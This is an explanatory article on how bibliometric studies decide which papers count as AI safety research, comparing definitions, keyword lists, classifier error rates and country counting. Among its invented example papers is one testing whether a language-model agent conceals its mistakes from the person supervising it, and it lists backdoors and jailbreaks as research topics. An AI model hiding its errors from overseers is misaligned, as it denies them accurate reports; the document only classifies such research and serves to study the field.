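# How bibliometric studies decide which papers count as AI safety research

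## What is being counted when studies count AI safety papers?

AI safety research is, roughly, work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People who want to know how much of it exists, how fast it is growing or which countries produce it usually count papers. Studies that measure research by counting and analysing publications and their citations are called bibliometric studies. In long-established disciplines, journals and library databases already classify many papers by field. AI safety papers have no generally accepted classification, so anyone counting them must first decide which papers to include, and that decision can change the count a great deal.

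### A field without a category

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes country counts of AI safety papers. In 2023 its staff wrote in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field had no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

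*The Alignment Journal*, which began inviting papers in 2026, concentrates on theoretical and conceptual work about aligning AI (getting it to act on human values and intentions). Its editors list benchmark and dataset papers among those they commonly decline without review, and for now they are unlikely to consider work on ethics, governance or security engineering. Many studies count all of these as safety research, so the journal's scope does not settle which papers belong in the field.

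Repositories don't identify safety papers any better. arXiv, the server where many AI researchers post papers before formal publication, sorts them by subject, but its *Category Taxonomy* has no entry for AI safety. Robustness, explanation and fairness fall under cs.LG (Machine Learning), computer ethics under cs.CY (Computers and Society), and security under cs.CR (Cryptography and Security). A paper on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice could reasonably go in cs.CR, cs.LG or cs.CL, the category for language processing, and each of these contains many papers unrelated to safety.

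*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) points out that general subject schemes mostly follow traditional disciplines such as biology and psychology, which makes it hard to find a field that cuts across disciplines and changes quickly. OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly works, uses a much finer scheme of 4,516 topics. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, its makers grouped papers that often cite one another and had a language model name each group. A topic built this way may not match anyone's definition of safety. ETO supplies its own true-or-false AI safety label for papers in OpenAlex, but its *Documentation* for the label says there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a particular paper qualifies.

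In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli compare the current use of "safety" in AI with its older use in safety science, and argue that the word has come to cover both milder harms and entirely new kinds of harm. If they are right, criteria for selecting papers that worked well for one decade may work badly for the next.

### Corpus, inclusion rule and method

Any count of safety papers depends on three choices. The corpus is the set of papers a study searches. The inclusion rule is the written definition or procedure for deciding whether a paper counts. The method is how the study applies that rule to every paper in the corpus.

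Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them down to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They left out arXiv preprints because preprints have not passed peer review, the same paper often appears both on arXiv and at a conference, and searching all of arXiv was not feasible. These reasons are sensible, but a conference corpus misses alignment research that never reaches a conference. *An Alignment Journal*, a post about the plans for the new journal, lists preprints, technical reports and online forums among the places where alignment research appears.

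ETO searches its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles, and shows the results in a public dashboard called the Research Almanac. Despite the corpus's size, the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, because ETO has found Chinese-language publication data difficult to obtain.

Inclusion rules vary just as widely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes any effort to reduce AI-related harms, whether immediate or long-term, physical or societal. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) count only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and they put most work on discrimination and privacy in a separate ethics category. ETO counts research that helps AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real use, a rule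 that lies somewhere between the other two.

The rule's effect is easiest to see when two studies search similar papers. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had covered many of the same conferences. The ethics labels agreed closely, but Silva and Oduro's safety class was narrower because Roytburg and Miller also count robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs) and explainability (whether people can see why it gave an answer).

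Researchers then have to apply the rule, usually to far more papers than anyone can read. They use keyword lists, classifiers trained on examples, large language models that classify each paper from its title and abstract, or hand coding, and many studies combine these. The same rule can give different counts under different methods. A keyword search for "alignment", for instance, also finds papers on lining up medical images. The software version can matter too. In October 2026 OpenAlex replaced the classifier that assigns papers to its topics but kept the topics the same, so counts of one topic from before and after the switch could differ even if no new paper had appeared.

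### Precision, recall and the base rate

Every method mislabels some papers. Four quantities describe how often, and what that does to a count:

- **Precision** = correctly flagged papers ÷ all flagged papers
- **Recall** = correctly flagged papers ÷ all true safety papers
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- **Base rate** = true safety papers ÷ all papers in the corpus

"True" here means that the paper really meets the inclusion rule. It does not mean that the rule is the right one.

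Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers, of which 50 are on safety. A method flags 60 papers, and 40 of those flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not safety | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Recall is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. F1, which combines the two and falls sharply if either is low, is 0.73. The base rate is 5%, but a study that relied on this method would report 6%, because it would count all 60 flagged papers. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, because the method labels 970 of the 1,000 papers correctly, but a method that flagged nothing would label 950 correctly.

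The reported share follows from the other figures:

reported share = base rate × recall ÷ precision

In the example, that is 5% × 0.80 ÷ 0.67, or 6%. When precision and recall are equal, the number of papers wrongly flagged equals the number missed, so the total is correct even if many individual labels are wrong. A high F1 therefore does not guarantee an accurate count. Aiken and colleagues report precision of 0.80, recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.77 for their cybersecurity classifier. For their classifier of papers on developing large language models, they report precision of 0.88, recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.93. If those rates hold across their whole corpus, the cybersecurity count is about 6% too low and the language model count is about 14% too high, even though the language model classifier has the higher F1.

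Studies can often include fewer irrelevant papers if they accept missing more relevant ones, and vice versa. OpenAlex used to tag each paper with every "concept" that scored above a set threshold. Searches by concept had high recall but low precision, so they returned many papers that were not really about the subject. Users can now count papers by their single main topic instead, which gives higher precision but misses papers whose main topic lies elsewhere.

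A method's precision in one corpus may not hold in another, because it depends on the share of papers that are about safety. False flags come from the papers that are not about safety, which make up nearly all of most corpora. If the same method is used on a corpus of 10,000 papers, of which only 1% are on safety, it still finds 80 of the 100 safety papers. It also wrongly flags about 208 of the other 9,900, the same rate of false alarms as before. Precision drops from 67% to 28%, and the reported share of safety papers is 2.9%, nearly three times the true share.

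Recall is harder to check than precision. A researcher can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged papers, but estimating recall requires searching the unflagged papers for missed safety papers. In the first example, that means reading about 94 unflagged papers for each missed safety paper.

### How a paper gets a country

Most country comparisons of this kind use full counting, in which a paper counts once for each country where at least one author has an affiliation. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac gives the example of a paper with one author at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo, which counts as one paper for the United States and one for Japan. A second Texas author would change nothing. The author's employer decides the country, and nationality plays no part. (Fractional counting, the usual alternative, would give each country half a paper.)

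A country's share is the number of safety papers with at least one author there, divided by all safety papers in the corpus. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Papers with no recorded affiliation stay in the total but may not count for any country, which lowers every country's share.

For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 papers for the United States (21%) and 6,772 for China (12%). An earlier ETO release, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and gave the United States 30% and China 12%. Thirty per cent of the roughly 45,000 papers in the earlier release is about 13,500, more than the later American count. Moving the window forward by a year should have raised the count, since American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Most likely the database, the labels or the method of calculating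 the share changed between the two releases, so reading the figures as a trend would suggest an American decline that probably did not happen.

### Two shares that seem to contradict each other

ETO used a very broad definition and a huge corpus, and found that about 2% of AI papers from 2018 to 2023 concerned safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower definition, which treats fairness, explainability and truthfulness separately, and reports a share of 8.3% among papers accepted in 2026 at two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML.

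Although the 8.3% share is based on a narrower definition, it is about four times ETO's 2% because the two figures come from different corpora. ETO's figure is a share of more than two million AI papers from across the scholarly literature, while the 8.3% is a share of about 12,000 papers from two selective conferences.

The corpora also cover different years, which probably explains most of the reversal. Silva and Oduro, using a similarly narrow rule at ten conferences, confirmed 320 safety papers among the 34,617 accepted from 2020 to 2023, or 0.9%. So the narrow rule did give the smaller share in roughly the period that ETO covered. By 2025 their figure had reached 6.4%. Measuring the effect of the definition alone would require applying both rules to the same papers.

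## What do different definitions of AI safety include?

Some definitions of AI safety restrict the kind of harm, some the kind of AI system, and some the circumstances in which the harm arises. So although people usually sort definitions into broad and narrow, one that looks narrow can include a paper that a broader one leaves out.

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), gives what is probably the broadest definition. Under its "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or deploying AI systems. These harms include bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, and the energy used in training. The definition leaves out some moral questions about AI, such as whether an algorithm's power over people is legitimate or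 how AI might open up new forms of political representation, because most research on them has a goal other than reducing harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast this definition with two others. The Catastrophic Conception confines the field to disasters that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and manages the risks. Because the Engineering Conception limits the field by method instead of by type of harm, it oddly excludes much of the philosophical argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous.

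### ETO's definition, clause by clause

ETO describes its definition as "broad by design", though it is narrower than the Safety Conception. To count as AI safety research, a paper must be "focused on" getting AI systems to perform their intended functions, with "minimal adverse side effects", in real-world use. ETO's notes on each phrase explain how to classify most of the hard cases.

ETO uses the OECD's broad definition of "AI system", which is roughly any machine-based system that takes in data and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This includes credit-scoring programs as well as chatbots.

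"Intended function" is harder to determine, because developers often don't state what they intend. Unless there is evidence otherwise, ETO assumes that nobody intends a system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. Presumably, designers of self-driving cars don't intend the cars to kill people, and designers of credit-scoring programs don't intend illegal racial discrimination. This assumption lets the definition cover bias even though it has no clause about justice, because a lender's model that discriminates is not performing its intended function. The clause works less well when harm is the purpose. If a government buys face recognition to track dissidents and the system tracks them accurately, it is performing its intended function, so the wording seems to give little reason to count research on how to stop it as AI safety research.

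ETO requires that side effects follow "directly and proximately" from what a deployed system does. Its example of something too remote is an article on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise certain types of governments. This test would presumably also exclude research on other slow, society-wide dangers, including some that people worried about catastrophe take seriously.

The clause about real-world conditions is based on the observation that a system's laboratory results may not carry over to actual use. The data may differ from the training data, the task may be harder, or someone may feed the system malicious inputs. The clause therefore covers research on robustness and on deliberate attacks.

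"Focused on" means that safety must be the paper's main subject. A short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The connection to safety must also be direct. An article on methods for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that utilitarianism is a better moral theory than duty-based ethics, and that developers should therefore favour it, probably wouldn't. A general improvement in accuracy or efficiency probably wouldn't count either, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

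Applied to research topics, the definition ordinarily includes:

- robustness to hostile, unfamiliar or corrupted inputs
- explainability
- alignment with human values and intentions, and reward specification (giving a system the goal its designers actually have in mind)
- unwanted bias in systems or in their data
- monitoring and control
- testing and verification in deployment environments
- user training, developer practices and governance measures that affect how a system behaves
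- putting a specific conception of fairness or ethics into practice in a system

ETO counts research on producing a system's inputs responsibly only to the extent that it directly affects the system's performance or side effects. Under this rule, it ordinarily excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. It also excludes arguments about what fairness or ethics should consist of, and research that uses AI against problems that exist independently of it, such as crime or network intrusion. Public policy papers are "less likely" to qualify because they mostly deal with other people's incentives to build safer systems. ETO also excludes studies of safety research, including bibliometric studies of the field.

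ETO also excludes research agendas. Read literally, this rule would exclude the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, helped set the field's early technical agenda. But ETO presents these lists as rules of thumb, and words like "ordinarily" and "most" leave much to judgement. For example, a paper proposing that hospitals audit their diagnostic software could count as a governance measure, which is included, or as public policy, which is probably excluded. If a paper's argument, subject or relevance to AI is unclear, ETO assumes that it doesn't qualify, which is a fairly strict default for a broad definition.

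### Frontier safety as one class among several

Silva and Oduro built their conference study on a different plan. ETO's label is a yes or a no, whereas they gave each paper exactly one of four classes according to its main focus:

- AI safety is work on highly capable systems and their catastrophic risks, which include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as well as misuse and loss of control.
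- AI ethics is work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.
- Reliability and explainable AI is work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
- General machine learning is everything else.

The count that put safety at 8.3% of recent conference papers uses nearly the same categories, plus one for truthfulness. That category includes work on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

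Studies that assign each paper to a single class must choose between overlapping fields, a choice that a yes-or-no label avoids. For example, a paper on bias in a large language model could reasonably belong to ethics or safety. Silva and Oduro classify it as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Roytburg and Miller instead have a "mixed" label for papers that use the vocabulary of both fields.

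Silva and Oduro classify papers by the kind of model studied as much as by topic. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is the largest part of their safety class, with 761 of its 2,182 papers. Explaining how a small medical classifier reached its diagnosis is closely related work, but they class it as reliability. ETO would count both as safety research.

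Their class also includes papers that ETO would probably reject. Its 28 papers on governance and policy include work on forecasting and one paper on the welfare of AI systems. Another 37 papers concern agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed agents reason, and some of these may be too abstract to meet ETO's test of direct relevance. Although there are few such papers, they prevent anyone from turning the broad count into the narrow one simply by deleting topics.

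Silva and Oduro chose this definition because it matches the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe the dangers that would make the companies add safeguards. They criticize the definition in their paper and adopted it to measure what it leaves out. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* uses a broader definition that also covers malfunctions and systemic risks.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as reliable, beneficial behaviour in non-adversarial environments. This definition puts existential risk under safety and deliberate attacks under security. Applying it to Silva and Oduro's safety class would probably remove the 549 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), about a quarter of the total.

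### Concordia AI's restriction to frontier models

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows AI safety work in China, counts what it calls "frontier AI safety" papers. Its main criterion is that a paper must deal with frontier models, primarily large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia had high confidence in the resulting dataset, which was clearly defined, but acknowledged that the restriction excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models.

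The definition covers a fairly broad range of topics: alignment, robustness, evaluations for hazardous capabilities, interpretability, and "systemic safety", which includes scientific misuse, cyberattacks, watermarking and deepfake detection. Watermarking and deepfakes would more likely fall under ethics in Silva and Oduro's scheme, which has subdomains for provenance and misinformation.

Concordia also separates safety from security, although the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Concordia excludes data security, the physical security of AI facilities and the cybersecurity of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), as well as lethal autonomous weapons. It includes the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and the robustness of frontier models to attack.

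Restricting which systems count affects which subjects seem to make up the field. Concordia found little Chinese interpretability work, which it attributed partly to much of that work using models below the frontier. In Silva and Oduro's study, interpretability is the largest subject. Some of this difference comes from the criteria, so comparing the two findings could make Chinese researchers seem to neglect interpretability more than they do.

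What counts as "frontier" also changes over time. In 2024 Concordia counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. Almost any chatbot that a researcher would study today meets that standard, so a definition fixed in 2024 would now exclude much less than it did then, while a threshold raised as the technology improved would exclude models that used to count. Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before its May 2024 report. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the 2026 edition counted 57 in April 2026. Growth on that scale is unlikely to be an artefact of the definition, but its exact size depends on the threshold used in each report.

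### Six invented papers under three definitions

The differences are easier to see on the same papers. Imagine six:

1. Several hospitals train a diagnostic model together without pooling their records, and add random noise so that nobody can recover a patient's data. (This is differentially private federated learning.)
2. Researchers plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in the training images of a traffic-sign classifier, which then misreads any sign with a yellow sticker.
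3. An audit finds that a hiring tool built on a large language model ranks women below equally qualified men.
4. A new filter protects a leading chatbot from jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into giving answers its makers have tried to block.
5. A small neural network spots intruders from patterns in network traffic.
6. A test checks whether an agent built on a leading language model conceals its mistakes from the person supervising it.

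The verdicts below are readings of the written definitions. None of the three organisations or research teams has labelled these papers.

| Invented paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro | Concordia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private federated learning | Out: privacy-preserving method | Out: ethics | Out: not a frontier model |
| 2. Backdoor in an image classifier | Probably in: robustness | Out: reliability | Out: not a frontier model |
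| 3. Gender bias in a hiring model | In: unwanted bias | Out: ethics | **Unclear**: large model, but the listed topics don't mention bias |
| 4. Jailbreak defence | In: robustness | In: safeguards | In: robustness |
| 5. Intrusion detection | Out: AI applied to another field's problem | Out: general machine learning | Out: not a frontier model |
| 6. Test for deceptive behaviour | Probably in: monitoring | In: scheming and deception | In: evaluations |

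Four of the six papers count as AI safety research under ETO's definition, two under Silva and Oduro's, and two or three under Concordia's. Two of ETO's four are only probable. The backdoor paper describes an attack and offers no defence, so a strict reader might say it doesn't help systems perform their intended functions, though ETO lists research into adversarial inputs as robustness. The deception test uses an invented scenario, while ETO's line on testing refers to deployment environments, but the paper probably still counts as work on monitoring and alignment.

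Small differences in what a paper studies can determine whether a definition includes it. If the backdoor were in an agent built on a large language model instead of the traffic-sign classifier, all three definitions would probably include the paper. Concordia's 2024 report describes such a paper, by researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI, as robustness work. If the intrusion detector's designers instead studied how attackers could fool it, the paper would be about an AI system's robustness, and ETO would have reason to count it. If the detector were a large language model, it would be unclear whether Concordia would include the paper, since systemic safety includes cyberattacks.

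ETO's definition is least clear about privacy, because it excludes "most" privacy-preserving research. A chatbot that reveals a stranger's medical history from its training data produces an adverse side effect in real use, so a paper on preventing this seems to fit the definition's main sentence. Whether a large body of privacy research counts as AI safety therefore depends on how a labeller interprets "most".

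### Should the border be broad or narrow?

Semafor reported in April 2024 that the meaning of AI safety had widened beyond existential risk, and that some people in the field criticised the change while others praised it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most developed defence of the wide meaning. They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's central research programmes have in common and should help to reduce harm. Alignment, robustness testing and interpretability all aim to prevent harm from AI, and so does work on bias and privacy. Their practical argument is that a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to, so a definition that marginalises present-day harms may leave useful work undone.

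Many people would call a car that fails to detect a pedestrian a safety problem, regardless of the size of the car's model. A count of AI safety research that left out work on preventing such failures would surprise them.

Silva and Oduro give what may be the best example in favor of a broad definition. They found papers showing that safety measures, including filters for toxic language and alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English. Those papers present the problem as one of ethics, so a count based on a narrow definition can include the paper that introduces a safeguard but omit the paper showing whom it harms. The companies' own frameworks also differ on whether safety includes such harms. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

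Defenders of a narrow definition sometimes argue that extinction risks matter more than other harms. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in an interview quoted by Silva and Oduro that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". If he is right, that is a reason to fund research on extinction risks first, but it doesn't show that work on other harms isn't safety research.

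The better argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one makes it harder to measure work on catastrophic risk. In Silva and Oduro's data, four subjects (control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk) account for 28 papers over six years, or 1.3% of the safety class. Including ethics papers, as a broader definition would, lowers the share to 0.4% of 6,408 papers, and including reliability papers would lower it further. An official checking whether anyone is working on AI systems that deceive their operators or help people make biological weapons would see thousands of safety papers. That total could double through work on fairness or image classifiers without any increase in work on catastrophic risk.

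The figure of 28 probably understates the relevant work. Each paper is assigned only one primary subdomain, so the count leaves out research on interpretability or on supervising very capable models, much of which is aimed at the same dangers. Some relevant work is also missing because it never reaches a conference. Even after a generous correction, the large total would still be a poor guide to the size of this small part.

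But the example also counts against relying on a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro's definition is already narrow, yet readers need the breakdown by subject to see that the four subjects account for only 28 of the total of 2,182. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a broad conception of the field concerns who should work together and whom policymakers should consult, not how to count papers. One can accept that conception and still want separate figures for bias, robustness and loss of control.

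A broad count with those subtotals would let readers who disagree about what counts as AI safety each find most of the figure they want, whereas a narrow total doesn't show how much work it excludes. But subtotals require researchers to assign each paper to a category as well as decide whether to include it, and a paper on bias in a language model is hard to place however many categories there are.

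## How do keyword lists select papers?

The easiest way to apply an inclusion rule is to search for words. A researcher lists terms that safety papers tend to use, and a program keeps every paper whose text contains at least one of them. The program doesn't check papers against the written definition, so it leaves out any that meet the definition but use none of the listed words.

### Building a query

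Most lists start from seed terms, which researchers take from surveys, policy documents or specialists. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) took phrases describing robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be) from three documents on recent progress in the field. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) describes a list that CSET built for AI as a whole, from seeds such as "machine learning". CSET's researchers searched for papers containing the seeds, noted which other terms appeared alongside them, checked the contexts, and kept the terms that tended to appear in relevant papers. They repeated this process to get 104 English terms, and got 35 Chinese terms from a separate search.

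Researchers then join the terms with OR, which widens a search, and AND, which narrows it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* joins a dozen terms with OR, among them "safety", "bias" and "adversarial", so a single match is enough for a paper to reach the next stage, where the researchers read its abstract. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, requires a match from each of three groups. A shortened version of its query looks like this:

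`(teen* OR child* OR student*) AND (LLM OR chatbot) AND (safety OR risks OR harms)`

The asterisk stands for any ending, so `teen*` finds "teenager". The term `student*` probably also finds papers on "student" models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. "Risks" has no asterisk, so a search engine that matches words exactly would not match the singular "risk".

The researcher must also choose which parts of a paper to search. Most of these studies search titles and abstracts, because a title alone contains few words and a full text contains many passing mentions. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) also searches author-assigned keywords. Roytburg and Miller took many of their records from a bibliography that has no abstracts. After filling gaps from three other databases, they still lacked abstracts for 801 of 15,407 papers from NeurIPS, a leading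 machine learning conference, so those papers could match only through their titles.

The last step is to prune the list. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* gathered 364 candidate terms from earlier studies of AI and cut them to 203 by dropping generic ones. The remaining terms still include "image processing", which appears in 579,306 papers. The five most frequent terms account for roughly half of the 5.2 million papers found, so keeping or dropping one common term can affect the selection more than keeping or dropping a hundred rare ones.

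Researchers disagree about which keywords are too generic. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, because many areas of machine learning use the phrase. Roytburg and Miller kept it as a safety term.

### The "Mind the Gap!" list

The appendix to *Mind the Gap!*, a conference study by Roytburg and Miller, includes both the keyword lists and the tests of them. Roytburg and Miller took terms from the headings and introductions of surveys in AI safety and AI ethics, and grouped them by theme. Two graduate researchers, one from each field, then reviewed the lists. The final lists had 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords.

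Some of the safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", clearly point to safety research, but others, such as "testing" and "validation", could appear in almost any machine learning abstract. The ethics list includes "trustworthy AI" and "data privacy", so a search using only the safety list could miss papers that describe their subject in those words.

A paper needed one match from either list to pass the first filter, which left 11,831 papers, about 12% of the corpus. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each remaining title and abstract and judged whether the paper's main topic was safety or ethics. It kept 6,442. By the model's judgement, then, nearly half of the keyword matches were off topic, but the proportion varied enormously between sources:

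| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |

Nearly every paper at FAccT is about ethics or safety, which explains its figure. In the ACL Anthology, terms like "hate speech" and "misinformation" probably matched many papers that use AI to detect such content, and the model had instructions to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field's problem.

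The keyword list matched 13% of papers at NeurIPS and 6% at ICLR, and almost all the ICLR matches were kept. The two conferences publish similar work, so subject matter seems unlikely to explain the gap. The search may have worked differently on the two sets of records.

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety list matched 68 of the 75 safety papers, a recall of 90.67%, and the ethics list matched 60 of the 75 ethics papers, or 80%. The safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so recall on papers from elsewhere is probably lower.

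The false positive rates, meaning the share of papers that a list matched wrongly, were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. These rates are hard to reconcile with the table, because the 75 unrelated papers came from NeurIPS, where only 13% of all papers matched anything. The explanation is probably that many of the false positives were ethics papers containing safety terms or safety papers containing ethics terms. Such errors do little harm in a study that combines the two fields, but they matter a great deal if the study needs to distinguish them.

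To check the language model, two people labelled 120 papers that it had classified. They agreed with each other on 111 papers, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 0.925 is exactly 111 ÷ 120, so it appears to be the uncorrected rate. Every paper in the sample had already matched a keyword, so the check could not reveal papers that the keywords had missed.

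Silva and Oduro later matched 4,317 of the papers in the *Mind the Gap!* dataset to their own. Of the 1,882 that the dataset labelled as safety, they classed 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 9.6% as ethics and 32.1% as general machine learning. The reliability share reflects their narrower definition of safety. The general machine learning papers are more troubling, because hardly any definition of safety would include them. Silva and Oduro explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which keeps a system close to actions it has data about. If they are right, neither the keywords nor the model excluded several hundred such papers. But their own labels also come from a language model, so the 32.1% measures a disagreement between two methods rather than a confirmed error rate.

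### Scoring a paper as safety, ethics or both

Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to place each of the 6,442 papers between the two fields:

score = safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". This gave 2,874 pure safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 pure ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed ones (9.5%).

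Here is an invented abstract:

> We use red teaming to look for gender bias in a language model that ranks job applicants. Guardrails made its answers more polite but did not reduce stereotyping, and further training on human feedback made the problem worse.

The paper matches three safety keywords ("red teaming", "guardrails" and "human feedback") and two ethics keywords ("gender bias" and "stereotyping"). Its score is the safety share of these matches, 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.6, so it is classed as mixed.

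Suppose the researchers had written "prejudice against women" instead of "gender bias", and "stereotypes" instead of "stereotyping". Neither new phrase is among the printed ethics terms. If the program looks for exact phrases, the score would rise to 3 ÷ 3, or 1, and a paper about discrimination in hiring would be classified as purely safety research.

Stray words can also push a paper the other way, so that an ethics paper that mentions "validation" once becomes mixed. The mixed class doesn't distinguish a score of 0.1 from one of 0.9. "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so under simple phrase matching a paper containing "AI transparency" could never be pure safety. The language model's filter doesn't correct any of this, because it determines only whether a paper stays in the dataset, and the score still depends on the words. Roytburg and Miller's main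 finding is that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Because they classify researchers by the scores of their papers, some of the separation they measured could reflect differences in vocabulary.

### Words with other meanings

*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from a risk framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. The terms included "safety", "security", "bias" and "robustness", but the study excluded "valid" and "accurate" as too broad. About 14% of the papers contained at least one term, seven times ETO's 2% share for safety papers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the periods overlap only partly and the terms also cover privacy and fairness, but so large a gap suggests that most papers containing these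 words aren't safety papers.

Probasco and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 for each term:

- **Safety:** Roughly half of the papers were about using AI to make something else safer, for example in construction, medicine or manufacturing. One describes a program that detects whether workers are wearing safety helmets.
- **Security:** Roughly half applied AI to security problems, mostly in computer networks. Another eight mentioned security only in passing, as when a paper on monitoring crops gives food security as its motivation.
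- **Bias:** Nearly two-thirds used the word in a technical sense, such as "inductive bias", the built-in assumptions that let a model generalise from examples. About a third dealt with racial or gender bias.
- **Reliability:** About a third were concerned with the reliability of something other than AI, such as a tunnel-boring machine.

Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the most-cited papers of one year may not be typical. Still, if half of all "safety" papers concern the safety of things other than AI, a count based on that word alone would have a precision of at most about 50%.

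Papers on vehicles are particularly hard to sort by keyword. About a third of the "safety" papers dealt with autonomous vehicles, mostly cars. Under ETO's definition, a paper on stopping a self-driving car's vision system from overlooking pedestrians would count as AI safety research, but a paper on using AI to plan safer road junctions would not. Both could easily contain "AI", "vehicle" and "safety", so no combination of those words would separate them.

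"Robustness" causes a different problem. In most of the papers that Probasco and colleagues read, the word had roughly the meaning NIST gives it, but many used it only to report that a new method had performed well under varied conditions. Machine learning papers routinely make this claim, and ETO's "focused on" test would exclude most of those that do. A search for "robust" also finds papers in robust statistics, a long-established branch of statistics that develops estimates that a few extreme data points can't distort.

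Longer phrases help separate different uses of the same word. A search for "gender bias" won't match "inductive bias", and the printed terms in Roytburg and Miller's list don't include "bias", "safety" or "alignment" on their own. Longer phrases also lower recall, since a search will miss a paper on aligning a chatbot with its users' wishes unless the paper contains some other listed phrase, such as "human feedback".

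### Missing words and ageing lists

Many safety papers don't present their work as safety research. Toner and Acharya credit two papers with introducing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. One is titled *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, and no sensible safety query would include any of those words. The other is titled *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The benchmark review's query would find that title through "adversarial", but it matches none of the terms printed in *Mind the Gap!*, the closest of which is "adversarial testing".

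Toner and Acharya used keywords only to find promising groups of papers linked by citations. They examined any group of mainly AI papers in which at least 5% contained a keyword, then read samples to decide which groups were about safety. This brought in papers without the keywords, but it also included some that aren't about safety.

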